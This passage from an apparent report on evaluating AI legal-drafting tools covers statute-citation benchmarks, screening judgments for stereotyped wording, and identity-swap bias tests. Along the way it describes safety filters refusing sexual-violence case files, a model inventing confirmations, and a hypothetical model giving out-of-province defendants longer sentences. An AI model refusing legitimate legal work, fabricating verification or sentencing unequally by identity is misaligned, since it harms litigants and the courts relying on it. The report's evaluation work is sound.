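| Model | Criminal provisions | Civil provisions | Administrative provisions | Civil outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 0.746 | 0.595 | 0.578 | 0.828 |
| LegalOne-8B | 0.718 | 0.424 | 0.379 | 0.786 |
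| DeepSeek-R1 | 0.687 | 0.232 | 0.542 | 0.782 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.677 | 0.442 | 0.563 | 0.780 |
| Qwen3-Max | 0.643 | 0.216 | 0.429 | 0.741 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.642 | 0.465 | 0.516 | 0.800 |

Every model predicts the outcome of a civil case better than it matches the court's provisions. The most striking example is DeepSeek-R1, which nearly equals GPT-5.4 on outcomes but scores half as high on provisions. A test of outcomes alone would not show this difference, which matters because a judgment that rests on the wrong article may be overturned on appeal.

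However, a low provision score does not prove that the reasoning was bad. DeepSeek-R1's civil reasoning matched more of the court's points than GPT-5.4's did (0.698 against 0.635). Some of the provisions it cited that differ from the court's may be defensible alternatives. Others may come from the wrong version of the law, since some of the judgments date from before the Civil Code took effect and some from after.

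Matching by article number can also miss errors. The first paragraph of Article 67 covers offenders who surrender voluntarily, while the third covers suspects who did not surrender but confessed. Both allow leniency, but the first allows more. A draft that confuses the two still gets full credit for citing Article 67.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues, who used the same benchmark, report combined scores for all three kinds of case. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.644 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.422. Their trained version of Qwen3-8B, which has only 8 billion parameters, did best with 0.689. Neither study tested OpenAI's GPT-6 models or Anthropic's Fable models.

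Most of the small model's improvement came from fine-tuning on 2.7 million examples from court documents, which raised its provision score from 0.315 to 0.667. Its score for civil outcomes rose much less, from 0.726 to 0.801. This suggests that the model largely learned which articles courts usually list in a given kind of case. That is useful for drafting, but it is a different skill from testing an article's conditions against unusual facts.

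### Rating relevance without a reference answer

A language model can also judge whether the cited law is relevant, which avoids treating the court's list as the only correct one. Hu, Gan and colleagues, who also devised the Non-Hallucinated Statute Rate, propose a Statute Relevance Rate, which scores how relevant the content of the cited statutes is to the question from 0 to 10. It is meant to catch real but irrelevant citations, such as a road safety provision in an answer about inheritance. They report that their training method improved the score by 37% over the original model.

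A relevance rating should catch gross errors like that one, but an article can be highly relevant and still not apply. Article 269 is about thieves who use violence to escape, so a model could reasonably rate it 9 or 10 for the camera case, even though the case doesn't meet a condition that takes up only a few words of the article.

Hu, Xiao and colleagues use a related rating as a training reward. Gemini 3 Pro Preview gives an answer 1 point if the cited statutes directly support its conclusion, 0.5 if they might support it, and 0 if they contradict it or are irrelevant. This rating would not catch the error in the camera case either, because Article 269 supports a conviction for robbery and the mistake is in the facts used to connect the article to that conclusion.

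Both ratings also cover only the provisions the draft cites. A draft that cites one highly relevant article could get top marks while leaving out four others.

### Matching the law and the facts separately

In *CitaLaw*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) built the syllogism into their scoring. They collected 500 legal questions from the public and 500 from China's national legal examination. Models answered them using a collection of law articles and, for the examination questions, earlier court cases.

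To score a cited case, one model extracts the circumstances, the illegal acts and the legal decision from both the case and the sentence that cites it. A second model, DISC-LawLLM, then rates how strongly each component of the case entails its counterpart in that sentence. A case can therefore score well on the acts but badly on the circumstances, so a lawyer can see which part of the comparison fails. In small samples, both steps agreed substantially with human annotators. However, the scores differed little between systems, which all scored between 60 and 74 out of 100 on every component.

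Law articles get a simpler check. A program matches each article to the most similar sentence in the answer, and DISC-LawLLM rates how far the article entails that sentence. This tests only whether the article supports the sentence. For example, "A thief who uses violence on the spot to avoid arrest is punished for robbery" follows from Article 269 regardless of what the man with the camera did. When Llama 3 8B received relevant articles before answering the public's questions, its score rose from 67 to 87. The articles supported its sentences better, but the score doesn't measure whether those articles applied to the facts.

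Dividing an article into its conditions gives a better test. In one task in *PLawBench* (2026), a repair shop has kept a customer's mobile phone, and the model must decide whether the customer can sue. Article 122 of China's Civil Procedure Law sets four requirements, and the marking scheme awards 10 points for each one that the answer analyses:

- The plaintiff has a direct interest in the case, here because the customer owns the phone.
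- The defendant is identifiable.
- The plaintiff makes specific claims and gives facts and reasons for them.
- The dispute is a civil matter that the court can hear.

An answer that only cites Article 122 earns few points, because the points are for connecting each requirement to the facts. But somebody has to write a marking scheme for each case, so the method suits a benchmark better than a court that receives new cases every day.

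### An agent with checking tools

Yang, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *LawThinker*, tried to automate this kind of analysis. Their agent searches for statutes and cases, and the program runs a separate checker after every search, whether or not the agent asks for it. The checker is the same model, Qwen3-32B, with different instructions. Three of its tools concern the choice of law:

- One retrieves the official text of the article, so that the model does not rely on its memory.
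- One tests the fit between law and facts. It uses the four elements of a crime in Chinese legal theory: the offender, the interest harmed, the state of mind and the conduct.
- One tests whether the article supports the proposed charge.

If the checker finds a problem, the agent can revise its reasoning or search again. In the camera case, the second tool should flag under "conduct" that the violence came three days after the theft.

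The researchers tested LawThinker on J1-EVAL, a set of 508 simulated situations in which a model advises clients, drafts documents or runs a trial. Across all tasks, they report a 24% improvement over Qwen3-32B alone and an 11% improvement over systems that follow a set workflow. The average of the fifteen published scores rises from about 46 out of 100 with Qwen3-32B alone to 58 with LawThinker, and more than a third of that increase comes from two scores for following the correct document format.

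The improvement in citing the right law is smaller:

| System | Law accuracy, civil trials | Law accuracy, criminal trials |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B alone | 17.3 | 33.9 |
| Search-o1 (the same model with search tools) | 21.2 | 39.5 |
| LawThinker | 23.2 | 40.4 |

Most of this gain comes from search. LawThinker beats Search-o1 by only 2 points in civil trials and 1 point in criminal trials, and some of that may come from its memory module rather than the checker. Removing the checker lowered LawThinker's performance in every type of task, so the checker does help overall. But these results give little reason to think it solves the problem of applicability.

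There are two likely reasons. First, a model that misreads a condition while drafting may well misread it again while checking, even with new instructions. Second, the test of law and facts uses the elements of a crime, which do not suit a civil dispute over a loan or a lease. A civil version would need to use the conditions of each type of claim instead.

### When several provisions seem to apply

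Yang and colleagues illustrate their method with the question of whether a man who has paid child support can reclaim the money after learning that he is not the father. Qwen3-32B's answer is yes, and it cites Article 985 of the Civil Code. The researchers agree that he can reclaim the money, but they call Article 985 inapplicable and give Article 122 as the correct basis.

Their example is questionable because the two articles contain almost the same rule. Under both, a person who gains a benefit without legal basis must return it to whoever suffered the loss. Article 985 adds three exceptions, including one for payments made to fulfil a moral duty. The mother might rely on that exception, so a careful judgment could reasonably cite Article 985 or both articles. An answer key that accepts only Article 122 would count a defensible choice as an error.

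In other cases, one provision takes priority over another. Article 266 of the Criminal Law covers fraud in general, but it does not apply where a more specific provision does, such as Article 224 on contract fraud. If a man obtains a deposit by signing a contract under a false name, his conduct may meet the conditions of both articles. A checker that tests only Article 266 would accept that article, so the checker also has to search for more specific offences. LawThinker's tool for finding related charges that are easy to confuse could be used for this search.

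Sometimes a party can choose which provision applies. A bus passenger hurt by careless driving may have one claim for breach of the transport contract and another in tort, the law of wrongful harm. Article 186 of the Civil Code lets the passenger choose between them. The checker must therefore read the claim as well as the facts to determine which articles the judgment should apply.

Lawyers may also disagree about what a condition means. In one examination question in CitaLaw, a thief who wants to conceal stolen goods injures a man who has come to the building to post flyers. Read literally, the conditions for robbery under Article 269 seem to hold. Candidates are asked to explain why this might be seen as intentional injury instead, but they could presumably defend the opposite view. In a case like this, a checker should report both readings, since answering only "applies" or "does not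 apply" would hide the disagreement.

### Conditions that require judgment

Some conditions depend on arithmetic. Under Article 65 of the Criminal Law, an adult is generally a recidivist if, within five years of finishing a prison sentence, they commit another intentional crime that warrants imprisonment. A program can calculate the interval once a model has extracted the dates. In ChJGBench, models did worse at identifying recidivists than at the much vaguer task of recognising whether a defendant had any mitigating circumstances. Gemini 3 Pro Preview scored 0.753 on the first task and 0.974 on the second.

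Other conditions are open-ended. Article 72 normally allows probation for a sentence of up to three years if the crime was relatively minor, the offender shows remorse, there is no danger of reoffending, and probation would not seriously harm the community. In the petrol case, the surrender and guilty plea are evidence of remorse, but the facts given to the models include little about the risk of reoffending and nothing about the community. The court granted probation, but it may have had information the models did not.

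A prison sentence without probation is therefore not necessarily a legal error. A checker can reasonably require the draft to address Article 72, link each condition to a fact, and identify any condition for which the file has no evidence. A judge can then decide whether the evidence is sufficient. Comparing the draft's sentence with the court's would not distinguish a draft that applies Article 72 and refuses probation from one that never addresses it.

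### Provisions that the draft leaves out

Recall shows missing citations, but only when there is a finished judgment to compare the draft with. A new case has no judgment yet, so the checker has to work out from the facts which provisions the draft should contain.

Su and colleagues trained a search program that takes the facts of a criminal case and lists the most relevant articles of law. Its first ten results included 83% of the articles the court had cited, compared with 26% for BM25, a standard keyword search. Keyword search works badly here because descriptions of events seldom use the statute's wording.

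However, it would produce many false alarms if used to check for omissions. On average, six or seven of the ten articles were not in the real judgment. Some of these may have been applicable articles that the court did not list, as with Article 52, but a clerk would still have to read them all.

Simple rules can find some omissions with fewer false alarms. For example, a program can check that a draft imposing a fine mentions Article 52, and that one granting probation mentions Articles 72, 73 and 76. These rules depend on the result the draft reached, so they would have missed the two drafts that left out probation in the petrol case. A rule that flags every prison sentence of three years or less with no mention of Article 72 would have caught both.

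Exceptions and defences are harder to check because the provision the draft omits may be in a different part of the law. In the phone repair case, a draft might order the shop to return the phone under Article 235 of the Civil Code, which lets owners recover property from someone who has no right to possess it. But if the repair bill is overdue, Article 447 may allow the shop to keep the phone until the customer pays. To find this omission, a checker has to search for provisions that could give the shop a right to possess the phone, and then look in the file for an unpaid bill. If the file does not show whether the customer paid, the checker should ask.

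## Screening the wording for discriminatory, prejudicial or harmful content

A draft can cite and apply the law correctly and still describe a party in terms no court should use. Software that screens the wording needs a standard for what is unacceptable, and the most detailed standards come from courts that have reviewed other courts' language.

### What courts have objected to

In *Case of Carvalho Pinto de Sousa Morais v. Portugal* (2017), the European Court of Human Rights examined a Portuguese judgment about a failed operation. A surgeon had injured a patient's nerve, leaving her incontinent, in pain and with difficulty walking, sitting and having sex. A lower court awarded her €80,000 for this. The Supreme Administrative Court reduced the sum to €50,000, partly because she had been ill before the operation and partly because she was 50 and had two children, "an age when sex is not as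 important as in younger years". It also cut the award for a maid from €16,000 to €6,000, partly because the patient "probably only needed to take care of her husband".

The Portuguese government called the wording unfortunate, but the European judges found discrimination by five votes to two. They accepted that a court may consider a claimant's age when it sets compensation, but objected that the Portuguese court had made an assumption about women of 50 with children without asking whether it was true of this woman. They also pointed to two male patients, aged 55 and almost 59, who had received €100,000 and €224,459 after losing their normal sex lives. The Portuguese courts had not considered whether those men already had children.

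In *Case of J.L. v. Italy* (2021), the European Court of Human Rights held that the wording of an appeal judgment violated a student's right to respect for her private life. She had accused seven men of gang rape. The trial court convicted six of them, and the Florence Court of Appeal acquitted them. The Florence judges mentioned her red underwear, her bisexuality and her casual relationships, inferred an "ambivalent attitude towards sex" from her artistic choices, and commented on her "non-linear life". The European Court did not decide whether the acquittal was right. It also did not fault the authorities for the hearings, where the presiding judge had stopped lawyers from pursuing irrelevant personal questions.

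The ruling also separates relevant from irrelevant personal facts. The woman's credibility was crucial, so the European Court of Human Rights accepted that the Florence judges might have had good reason to mention her earlier relationships with the accused and her conduct that evening. It saw no good reason to mention her family situation, her other relationships, her sexual orientation, her clothes or the subjects of her art.

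One judge dissented, arguing that the criticised passages were statements of fact taken out of context. He also quoted the start of the Florence court's legal analysis, where the court promised to set aside "moralising judgments or ethical prejudices". A screening program should not count such a promise in a text's favour.

Some courts have also published guidance in advance. The Supreme Court of India's *Handbook on Combating Gender Stereotypes* (2023) lists about 40 expressions with replacements, such as "street sexual harassment" for "eve teasing", and describes common patterns of stereotyped reasoning. In July 2026, the same court approved a report, *Judgments and Gender*, in *In Re* (2026). An expert committee had analysed 125 trial court judgments and compiled a table of about 50 problematic phrases. The court made the report a mandatory guide in cases involving sexual offences or vulnerable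 people, and ordered the police to follow it when they register complaints and file charges. The report came out on August 3, according to LiveLaw's *Gender Sensitivity And Compassion In Writing Judgments* (2026).

China's Supreme People's Court issued guidance on the reasoning in judgments in 2018. It prohibits expressions that demean a person's dignity or are strongly emotional. Judges in England and Wales have the Equal Treatment Bench Book, a general guide to treating people fairly in court.

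### Two meanings of "prejudicial"

Prejudicial wording can be biased against a group, as in "Workers of this sort seldom honour their debts", from the invented judgment about a tenant from Henan. Lawyers also call text prejudicial when it treats guilt as settled before anyone has proved it. An order that sets bail for "the thief" does this without mentioning any group.

Whether a word is prejudicial can depend on the stage of the case. Under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, everyone charged with a crime is presumed innocent until proved guilty. Calling a defendant a "thief" is therefore improper in a bail order but can be accurate in a sentencing decision after conviction. A checker needs information about the type of document and what the court has already decided.

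Replacing prejudicial wording can make a text legally inaccurate. Indian judgments often call the complainant in a rape case the "prosecutrix". The Supreme Court of India's 2026 table replaces this with "Victim / Survivor / Complainant", but of these three terms, only "complainant" leaves open before the verdict whether a crime took place. The European judges in the Italian case wrote "presumed victim". The Indian table also replaces "she was enticed away" with wording that says the accused lured or abducted the victim. If a program used that wording in a summary of disputed facts, the summary would present as fact what the prosecution still had to prove.

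A sympathetic generalisation can be prejudicial in both senses. The 2026 report lists a 1996 judgment as progress in Indian law and summarises it as noting that no woman would humiliate herself by making a false allegation. This is an assumption about all women, and a court that relied on it would put the defendant at a disadvantage before hearing the evidence. By the standard of the Portuguese case, a checker should flag it even though it favours the complainant.

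### The same words in different roles

The 2023 handbook rejects the phrase "woman of easy virtue". Two cases in the Supreme Court of India's 2026 report show that a reviewer who finds the phrase still has to check how it is used. In one, the Allahabad High Court condemned a lawyer for using it about a rape complainant, and needed to quote it to explain what the lawyer had done wrong. In the other, the Bombay High Court was defending the complainant's rights, but wrote in its own voice that "a woman may be having easy virtue" but still has a right to say no.

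Offensive or sensitive words can have at least three roles in a judgment:

- They can be testimony. In the Italian case, two security guards saw a drunk woman who did not seem able to resist. Two men were holding her up and touching her intimate parts, and other men surrounded them. When the guards asked what was going on, the men answered, "It's not our fault she's a nympho". The European judges quoted this because it was part of the guards' evidence.
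- They can be a fact that the law requires. In China's Guiding Case 185, a resort company rejected a job applicant and recorded the reason as "Henan person". The applicant sued for discrimination, so the court could not explain its decision without those words. In a hate crime case, a slur may be the main evidence of motive.
- They can be the court's own generalisation, such as the Portuguese remark about women of 50.

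Normally only the last is a fault, but the Italian case shows that a court can also misuse true facts and real testimony. The defendants had told the trial court that the woman displayed her red underwear while riding a mechanical bull. The Florence judges were at fault for repeating this detail because it had no bearing on her credibility, even though they did not invent it or state a general rule about women who wear red underwear. To find such a fault, a checker has to know which questions the court was deciding, as it also must when testing whether a provision applies.

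Working out who is speaking can be difficult. In the Italian case, the European Court of Human Rights summarised the defendants' story over several paragraphs. One sentence describes the woman as walking without difficulty and "teasing them", without attributing this to the defendants. A human reader knows that it is their version because earlier sentences attribute it to them and the verbs stay in the past perfect. A program that examined one sentence at a time would attribute it to the judges. Chinese verbs have no tense, so a program would have even fewer clues in a Chinese judgment.

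### Word lists

The simplest screening method searches the draft for listed expressions. The program converts the text to a standard form, so that "prostitutes" matches "prostitute", and then reports every match, often with a suggested replacement. This takes little computing power and gives the same result every time.

The Indian lists show what goes wrong if a program applies them literally. Their entries include these words:

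| Listed word | Meaning the court had in mind | Sentence that would trigger a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Keep | A man's mistress | The shop may keep the phone until the customer pays. |
| Provider | A family's breadwinner | The internet service provider breached the contract. |
| Violated | Raped or assaulted | The search violated the Constitution. |
| Honour | A woman's or family's reputation | The bank refused to honour the cheque. |

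Software that labels parts of speech could distinguish the verb "keep" from the noun. It would not help with "violated", which is a verb in both senses. The handbook's entry includes the example "he violated her", which is enough for a judge to tell the two senses apart, but not for a program that matches single words.

Wording taken from statutes also causes false alarms. The Supreme Court of India added a note to its handbook on August 22, 2023, allowing "prostitute" where legislation requires the word. The 2026 report has similar exceptions for "prostitute", "brothel" and "disrobing". It has none for "outraged the modesty", although assaulting a woman with intent to outrage her modesty was an offence under the Indian Penal Code and still is under the code that replaced it in 2024. Judges have to be able to name the offence, so a program would need to compare each match with the wording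 of the charge before reporting it.

The two lists also disagree:

| Expression | 2023 handbook | 2026 report |
|---|---|---|
| Mistress | A woman with whom a man has had relations outside marriage | Partner or girlfriend |
| Homosexual | An acceptable replacement for a slur | Replace with "gay" |
| Violated | Replace when it means raped or assaulted | Appears in recommended wording, such as "violated bodily autonomy" |
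| Whore | Woman | Survivor or victim |

A tool that used the 2023 list would therefore flag some wording recommended in 2026. "Survivor" is also a poor general replacement for "whore", because the insulted woman may be a witness or the defendant. In its 2026 judgment, the Supreme Court of India said that appropriate language continues to evolve and told the judiciary to revise the guidance periodically, so a word list needs an edition and a date.

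Some recommended replacements are wrong. The 2026 report describes *Thirunangai* as a Tamil term for a transgender woman, calls this and several similar terms implicitly pejorative, and recommends "intersex" instead. But being intersex means having physical sex characteristics that do not fit the usual definitions of male or female, while being transgender concerns gender identity. Replacing the term automatically would put a false statement about the person into the judgment.

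The court criticised earlier guidelines for relying on an anglicised model of how courts work. Many Indian judgments come from courts that use regional languages, so an English list misses what their judges write. Even a good translation may not help, because a prejudicial remark can consist entirely of ordinary words. The 2026 report quotes one in Hindi that asks a woman whether she has come to file a complaint wearing lipstick.

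The European cases show the same limit more clearly. Neither Indian list contains an expression that matches the passages the European judges criticised. Yet a search for the listed expressions would flag the judges' own judgment in the Italian case, which mentions that the woman had played a prostitute in a short film and that she accused the authorities of having violated her personal integrity. The lists were not written for Portugal or Italy, but a longer list would not solve the problem, because it would have to include ordinary words such as "husband", "underwear" and "50 years old".

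Many entries cannot be used as replacement wording. For a description of a complainant who raised no "hue and cry", the 2026 table gives the judge advice to avoid victim-blaming and focus on facts. For "she was a consenting party", it gives the legal rule that minors cannot consent. If the complainant is an adult, the court may have to decide whether she consented.

The Supreme Court of India intended its table for human readers. The table does not record how often each phrase occurred in the 125 judgments or how often its use was justified, so a court cannot use it to estimate a program's precision or recall. A court that wants to use the table in software would have to measure both on its own documents. The table is likely to work best on fixed expressions in the court's own words, once the program has excluded quotations and the names of offences.

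### Trained classifiers

A classifier learns from examples instead of following a list. People label passages as acceptable or unacceptable, and the program learns which features go with each label. It then scores each new passage and flags any that score above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold catches more unacceptable passages but also flags more acceptable ones.

The result depends on the labels. Researchers usually ask at least two people to label the same passages and then measure their agreement. Simple percentages are misleading when faults are rare. Suppose two lawyers each flag 20 of 1,000 sentences, but only 10 of those are the same. They agree on 980 sentences, or 98%, mostly because both left nearly everything unflagged. Cohen's kappa corrects for agreement that would occur by chance:

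κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, 0.98, and *p*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, 0.02² + 0.98² = 0.9608. Kappa is about 0.49, so the lawyers agree only moderately about what counts as a fault. If a classifier were trained on one lawyer's labels, many of its flags would be wrong according to the other lawyer's labels.

Experienced judges disagree as well. Two of the seven judges in the Portuguese case dissented. According to a concurring opinion, they saw a difference in treatment by age, and objected that the majority had not properly compared the case law on men and women. In the Italian case, the dissenting judge considered some statements factual that the others considered judgmental. These judges had read the whole judgment and heard arguments from both sides, so they had much more information than a person who labels isolated sentences.

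If most of the faulty training passages come from rape trials and most of the sound ones from contract disputes, a classifier can score well by recognising the subject. It would then flag careful judgments about rape and miss a stereotype in a dispute over a loan. To prevent this, the training set should contain pairs of passages that describe the same facts, one with an improper generalisation and one without. Passages from one case should never appear in both the training and test sets, because the classifier could recognise the names and events.

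An existing toxicity classifier, a program that detects insults, threats and hate speech, is probably poorly suited to screening judgments. Companies generally build these classifiers to moderate online comments, where crude language and hostility often go together, but in a judgment one often appears without the other. A classifier would probably flag the guards' testimony about the "nympho" remark, which is crude but belongs in the judgment, and miss the stereotype in the Portuguese sentence about sex after 50, because the wording is polite.

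This prediction is based on how such classifiers learn, and the benchmarks described so far do not test it. A low error rate on social media posts is very weak evidence that a classifier will work well on court judgments, where faults are rarer and acceptable documents quote far more abuse.

### Asking a model who is speaking and why

A language model can read a passage with its context, so developers can ask it to identify the roles that word lists ignore. A prompt that asks only "Is this text discriminatory?" leaves the model to decide what matters. A better one would make it answer several smaller questions before it reaches a verdict:

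1. Divide the draft into clauses, and keep the surrounding paragraphs available. The Portuguese sentence contains both a legitimate fact (the patient's age) and an improper assumption.
2. Name the speaker. Copy the words that attribute the statement, such as "the witness said", even if they come several sentences earlier.
3. State the function. The clause may be testimony, a party's argument, a term from a statute, a finding of fact, an assumption made for the sake of argument, or a generalisation.
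4. Name the target, meaning the person or group described and the attribute mentioned.
5. State which legal question the clause helps to answer, and identify the evidence for it.
6. Only then decide whether to accept the clause, flag it or send it to a person because an earlier answer is uncertain.

Applied correctly to the examples above, the procedure would produce results like these:

| Content | Speaker | Function | Target | Result |
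|---|---|---|---|---|
| The woman is "a nympho" | The accused men, quoted by two guards | Testimony about the evening | The complainant | Accept, with the attribution |
| The patient was 50 | The court | Finding relevant to compensation | The patient | Accept |
| Sex matters less at that age | The court | Generalisation | Women of 50 with children | Flag |
| The student displayed red underwear | The court, repeating the defendants' evidence | Reason to doubt her credibility | The complainant | Flag as irrelevant |
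| "Outraged the modesty" | The legislature, quoted in the charge | Name of the offence | The complainant | Accept |

The third step includes assumptions made for the sake of argument because courts use them to reject stereotypes. In *State (NCT of Delhi) v. Pankaj Chaudhary*, the Supreme Court of India held that even a complainant who had been promiscuous has the right to refuse sex. The court meant that the accusation would make no difference if it were true, without finding that it was.

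The separate answers also give a lawyer something to check. GPT-5 invented confirmations when Verma tested it on page references, and a model could also invent a speaker. String matching can confirm that the attribution the model copied appears in the draft, but not that it covers the clause in question, so a person should check any attribution that comes from much earlier in the text.

This procedure is a proposal based on how the two European cases were decided, and it has no measured error rate. A fair test would need passages in every role, including many judgments that quote abuse properly, and should report errors for each role separately. A model that flags every slur could score well on a test set made up mostly of slurs in the court's own voice, but it would be useless in a court that hears hate crime cases because it would also flag slurs that the court quotes properly.

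Screening a long judgment could also produce many false alarms. If the model wrongly flagged only 1% of 5,000 clauses, a clerk would have 50 to read. A court could reduce false alarms by screening only its own reasoning and using the rest of the document as context, but it would then miss irrelevant personal details in the statement of facts.

### Faults that contain no offensive words

Selective use of facts is the hardest fault to see in a single sentence. In the Italian case, the Florence judges treated the woman's decision to act in a violent and sexually explicit film as a sign of her attitude to sex, but drew no such conclusion about the accused man who had written and directed it. The European Court of Human Rights agreed that they were right not to comment on his film-making, but its point was that they should not have commented on her acting either.

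A checker could look for this by listing every inference in the draft about a person's character, along with the fact behind it, and then searching the case file for a comparable fact about the other side. If the draft bases a conclusion on one fact and ignores the other, a judge should see both. The checker needs the whole file because the draft alone won't show what was left out.

Checking for unequal scepticism towards witnesses needs a similar comparison, but the checker should also ask whether each doubt comes from evidence in the case or from an assumption about that kind of person. A draft that doubts one witness ten times and another twice may be fair. The trial court in Florence, for example, rejected parts of the woman's account for reasons that had nothing to do with her sex life. Phone records contradicted her about where the car had been parked, and a reconstruction showed that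 she could not have walked back to her bicycle from there. Three witnesses supported her account of leaving the venue, so the court believed it and rejected the men's description of the mood as festive.

Questions can also contain such assumptions. The committee behind the 2026 Indian report found questions such as why the woman was there at that time, why she wore those clothes and why no man accompanied her. LiveLaw describes a judge's question that implied a child's location explained the crime against her. A program that looks only for false or insulting statements would miss these questions because they don't state anything. It would have to check what the answer could prove. The time the woman left her house may matter if the defendant has an alibi, but her reason for being out late does not.

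Some coded terms sound like praise. The Supreme Court of India's handbook replaces "chaste woman" and "career woman" with "woman", and the 2026 table does the same with "self-respecting woman". Each compliment implies that other women deserve less respect or protection. A classifier trained to detect hostility is unlikely to flag these terms. Other phrases excuse the offender. The 2026 report criticises a 1979 judgment in which the Supreme Court attributed a rape to "sex stress".

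An assumption can also be written as if it were a finding. The handbook gives an example from the Kerala High Court, which wrote in 2017 that a "girl aged 24 years is weak and vulnerable". Her age could have come from the file, but it is not evidence that she is weak. A checker can catch some of these sentences by asking what evidence supports each description of a person. If the only support is that the person belongs to a group, the sentence is a stereotype, even if it contains no word from any list.

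### What safety filters leave out

Companies that run language models often add safety filters, which block requests or answers involving subjects such as sexual violence. These filters cause problems for legal work because criminal courts have to describe crimes. The two most detailed sources used here on judicial wording, the Italian case and the 2026 Indian report, are both about sexual offences.

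The filters have already limited which decisions a legal benchmark includes. When Demir and Canbaz built PARCEL, the test of whether New York decisions support claims about them, they excluded decisions that triggered a model's safety filter, such as those with detailed descriptions of sexual violence or homicide. They also excluded decisions shorter than 2,000 characters. They do not report how many decisions they excluded or how this affected the results.

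This biases the benchmark if models perform differently on the missing cases. Suppose that a fifth of a criminal court's decisions trigger the filter. A checker classifies 97% of claims correctly for the other decisions but only 80% for these. Its accuracy for the whole court is:

0.8 × 97% + 0.2 × 80% = 93.6%

If the checker refuses to read the filtered decisions, it answers correctly for only 77.6% of the claims. On a benchmark without those decisions, it would score 97% in both situations. These figures are invented, and the real difference could be small or even go the other way, but that benchmark could not measure it.

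The selection may also favour Gemini 3 Flash, which apparently wrote PARCEL's claims. If its filter decided which decisions stayed in, the test contains only material that the filter did not block, while other models could still have refused some of it. Excluding short decisions may have made the test easier for all the models. Short decisions often give few reasons, so more of what lawyers attribute to them may be missing from the text, and the models had the most difficulty detecting missing support.

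In LexEval, the large Chinese benchmark, Li and colleagues also removed discriminatory, explicit, violent and offensive content from the data, although some of the questions concern bias and discrimination. This filtering protects people who use the data, but it also means that a model could do well on those questions without having to decide whether a slur in a witness statement belongs there.

Benchmark builders could report how many documents a filter removed, by type of case, and have lawyers write the test items for those documents by hand. They should count refusals separately from wrong answers. A court's screening tool should also separate refusals from results. If a blocked request returns an empty list of problems, poorly designed software will display it as a clean result. The tool should mark the document "not screened" and send it to a person. A court could also run an open-weight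 model on its own computers, which removes the provider's filter, although the model may still refuse.

### When the tool rewrites the text

Many writing tools correct a fault as soon as they find it, which can remove evidence from a judgment. If a tool changed the men's remark in the Italian case to "the men made a derogatory comment", readers would no longer know what the guards had heard. If it replaced "tutored child" with "child witness", as the Supreme Court of India's table suggests, it could delete the defence's argument that an adult had told the child what to say. The court has to answer that argument even if it rejects it.

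Rewriting can also prejudge the case. The 2026 table replaces "physical relationship" with "sexual assault / rape" only if the act was not consensual or the victim was a minor. A program that ignores this condition presents a disputed allegation as a finding of guilt. Rewriting can also corrupt quotations. Many older Indian precedents contain the word "prosecutrix", and a tool that changes it to "survivor" inside quotation marks misquotes the case, which a citation checker should then report as an error.

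It is safer for the tool to leave quotations, testimony and the names of offences unchanged. For text in the court's own voice, it can suggest a change, show the original beside it and let the judge choose. The record should keep the original version, because biased wording may be the only visible sign of a biased decision. If a tool had deleted the sentence about the Portuguese patient's age, her compensation would still have been €50,000, but she would have been much less likely to find out why.

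## Testing whether a party's identity changes the generated result

A draft can use respectful language throughout and still give a party a worse result because of who they are. Suppose a model drafts sentencing decisions for two thieves who each stole a phone worth 4,000 yuan. The cases are identical except that one thief is local and the other comes from another province. The model gives the local 8 months in prison and the outsider 11. Both drafts cite the correct law, Article 264 of China's Criminal Law, and both sentences are within its three-year maximum for such a theft. Neither draft contains a prejudiced word, so a reader can see the unequal treatment only by comparing the two.

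### How an identity-swap test works

In an identity-swap test, the tester takes a case, changes one personal attribute that the law treats as irrelevant, and keeps everything else the same. The model then generates a result for each version, preferably several times and always with the same settings. The tester compares the charge, the sentence or damages, and the reasoning across versions. The reasoning can differ even if the result doesn't, for example if the model treats a guilty plea as a sign of remorse in only one version.

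Two measures summarise the results:

- Rate of changed results = cases in which the two versions get different results / all cases tested
- Average difference = sum of (result for the changed version − result for the original) / all cases tested

Here are invented sentences, in months, for six thefts:

| Case | Local defendant | Defendant from another province | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 12 | +2 |
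| 2 | 8 | 8 | 0 |
| 3 | 14 | 12 | −2 |
| 4 | 9 | 12 | +3 |
| 5 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| 6 | 6 | 9 | +3 |

The result changed in four of the six cases (67%), and outsiders' sentences were one month longer on average. The rate counts changes in either direction, including case 3, where the outsider got a shorter sentence. In the average, case 3 cancels out case 1. A model could therefore change the sentence in every case and still have an average difference of zero.

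Models also give different answers to the same prompt, so the tester needs to know how much the results vary without a swap. If running the original version twice changes the sentence in three of the six cases, a rate of four in six is hardly evidence of bias. For the average difference, the standard error shows how far chance could have moved it:

standard error = *s* / √*n*

Here *s* is the standard deviation of the differences (2 months) and *n* is the number of cases. The standard error is 0.82 months, which gives a 95% confidence interval from −1.1 to +3.1 months. This interval includes zero, so the six cases are compatible with no bias. If 600 cases had the same average and spread, the interval would run from 0.84 to 1.16 months, and chance would be a very unlikely explanation.

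At a temperature of 0 (temperature controls how randomly a model picks its words), a model usually repeats its answer to an identical prompt, but any small edit to the prompt may still change the answer. A careful test therefore includes a control swap, which changes a detail with no legal or social meaning, such as the defendant's shoe size. The test provides evidence that a party's identity matters only if changing it has a larger effect than the control swap.

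### JudiFair

The early tests were too small for this kind of statistics. *Evaluation Ethics of LLMs in Legal Domain* (2024) included a robustness criterion, which required a model to answer consistently when users rephrased a question or worded it suggestively. *LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports that this evaluation used only 11 judicial documents. With the spread in the theft example, a test on 11 cases could not reliably detect a difference of less than about 1.3 months.

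Hu, Xue and colleagues built JudiFair from 1,100 Chinese criminal cases. It has 65 attributes, called labels, with 161 possible values in total. Twenty-five labels concern the crime and the people involved in it, such as the defendant's ethnicity, the victim's religion and the time of the offence. The other 40 concern the procedure, such as the judge's age, the defence lawyer's education, the level of the court and whether the trial was broadcast online. The researchers report 177,100 case descriptions, which is exactly 1,100 times 161, so the total seems to include combinations that they later excluded because the attribute can lawfully affect the sentence.

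Each JudiFair prompt told the model to act as a judge and included a statement such as "Defendant has no savings". The model returned only the offence, the verdict, the type of punishment and its length. JudiFair therefore can't show how identity affects a court's reasoning, and a model that had to write out its reasons might produce a different sentence.

The study uses three measures:

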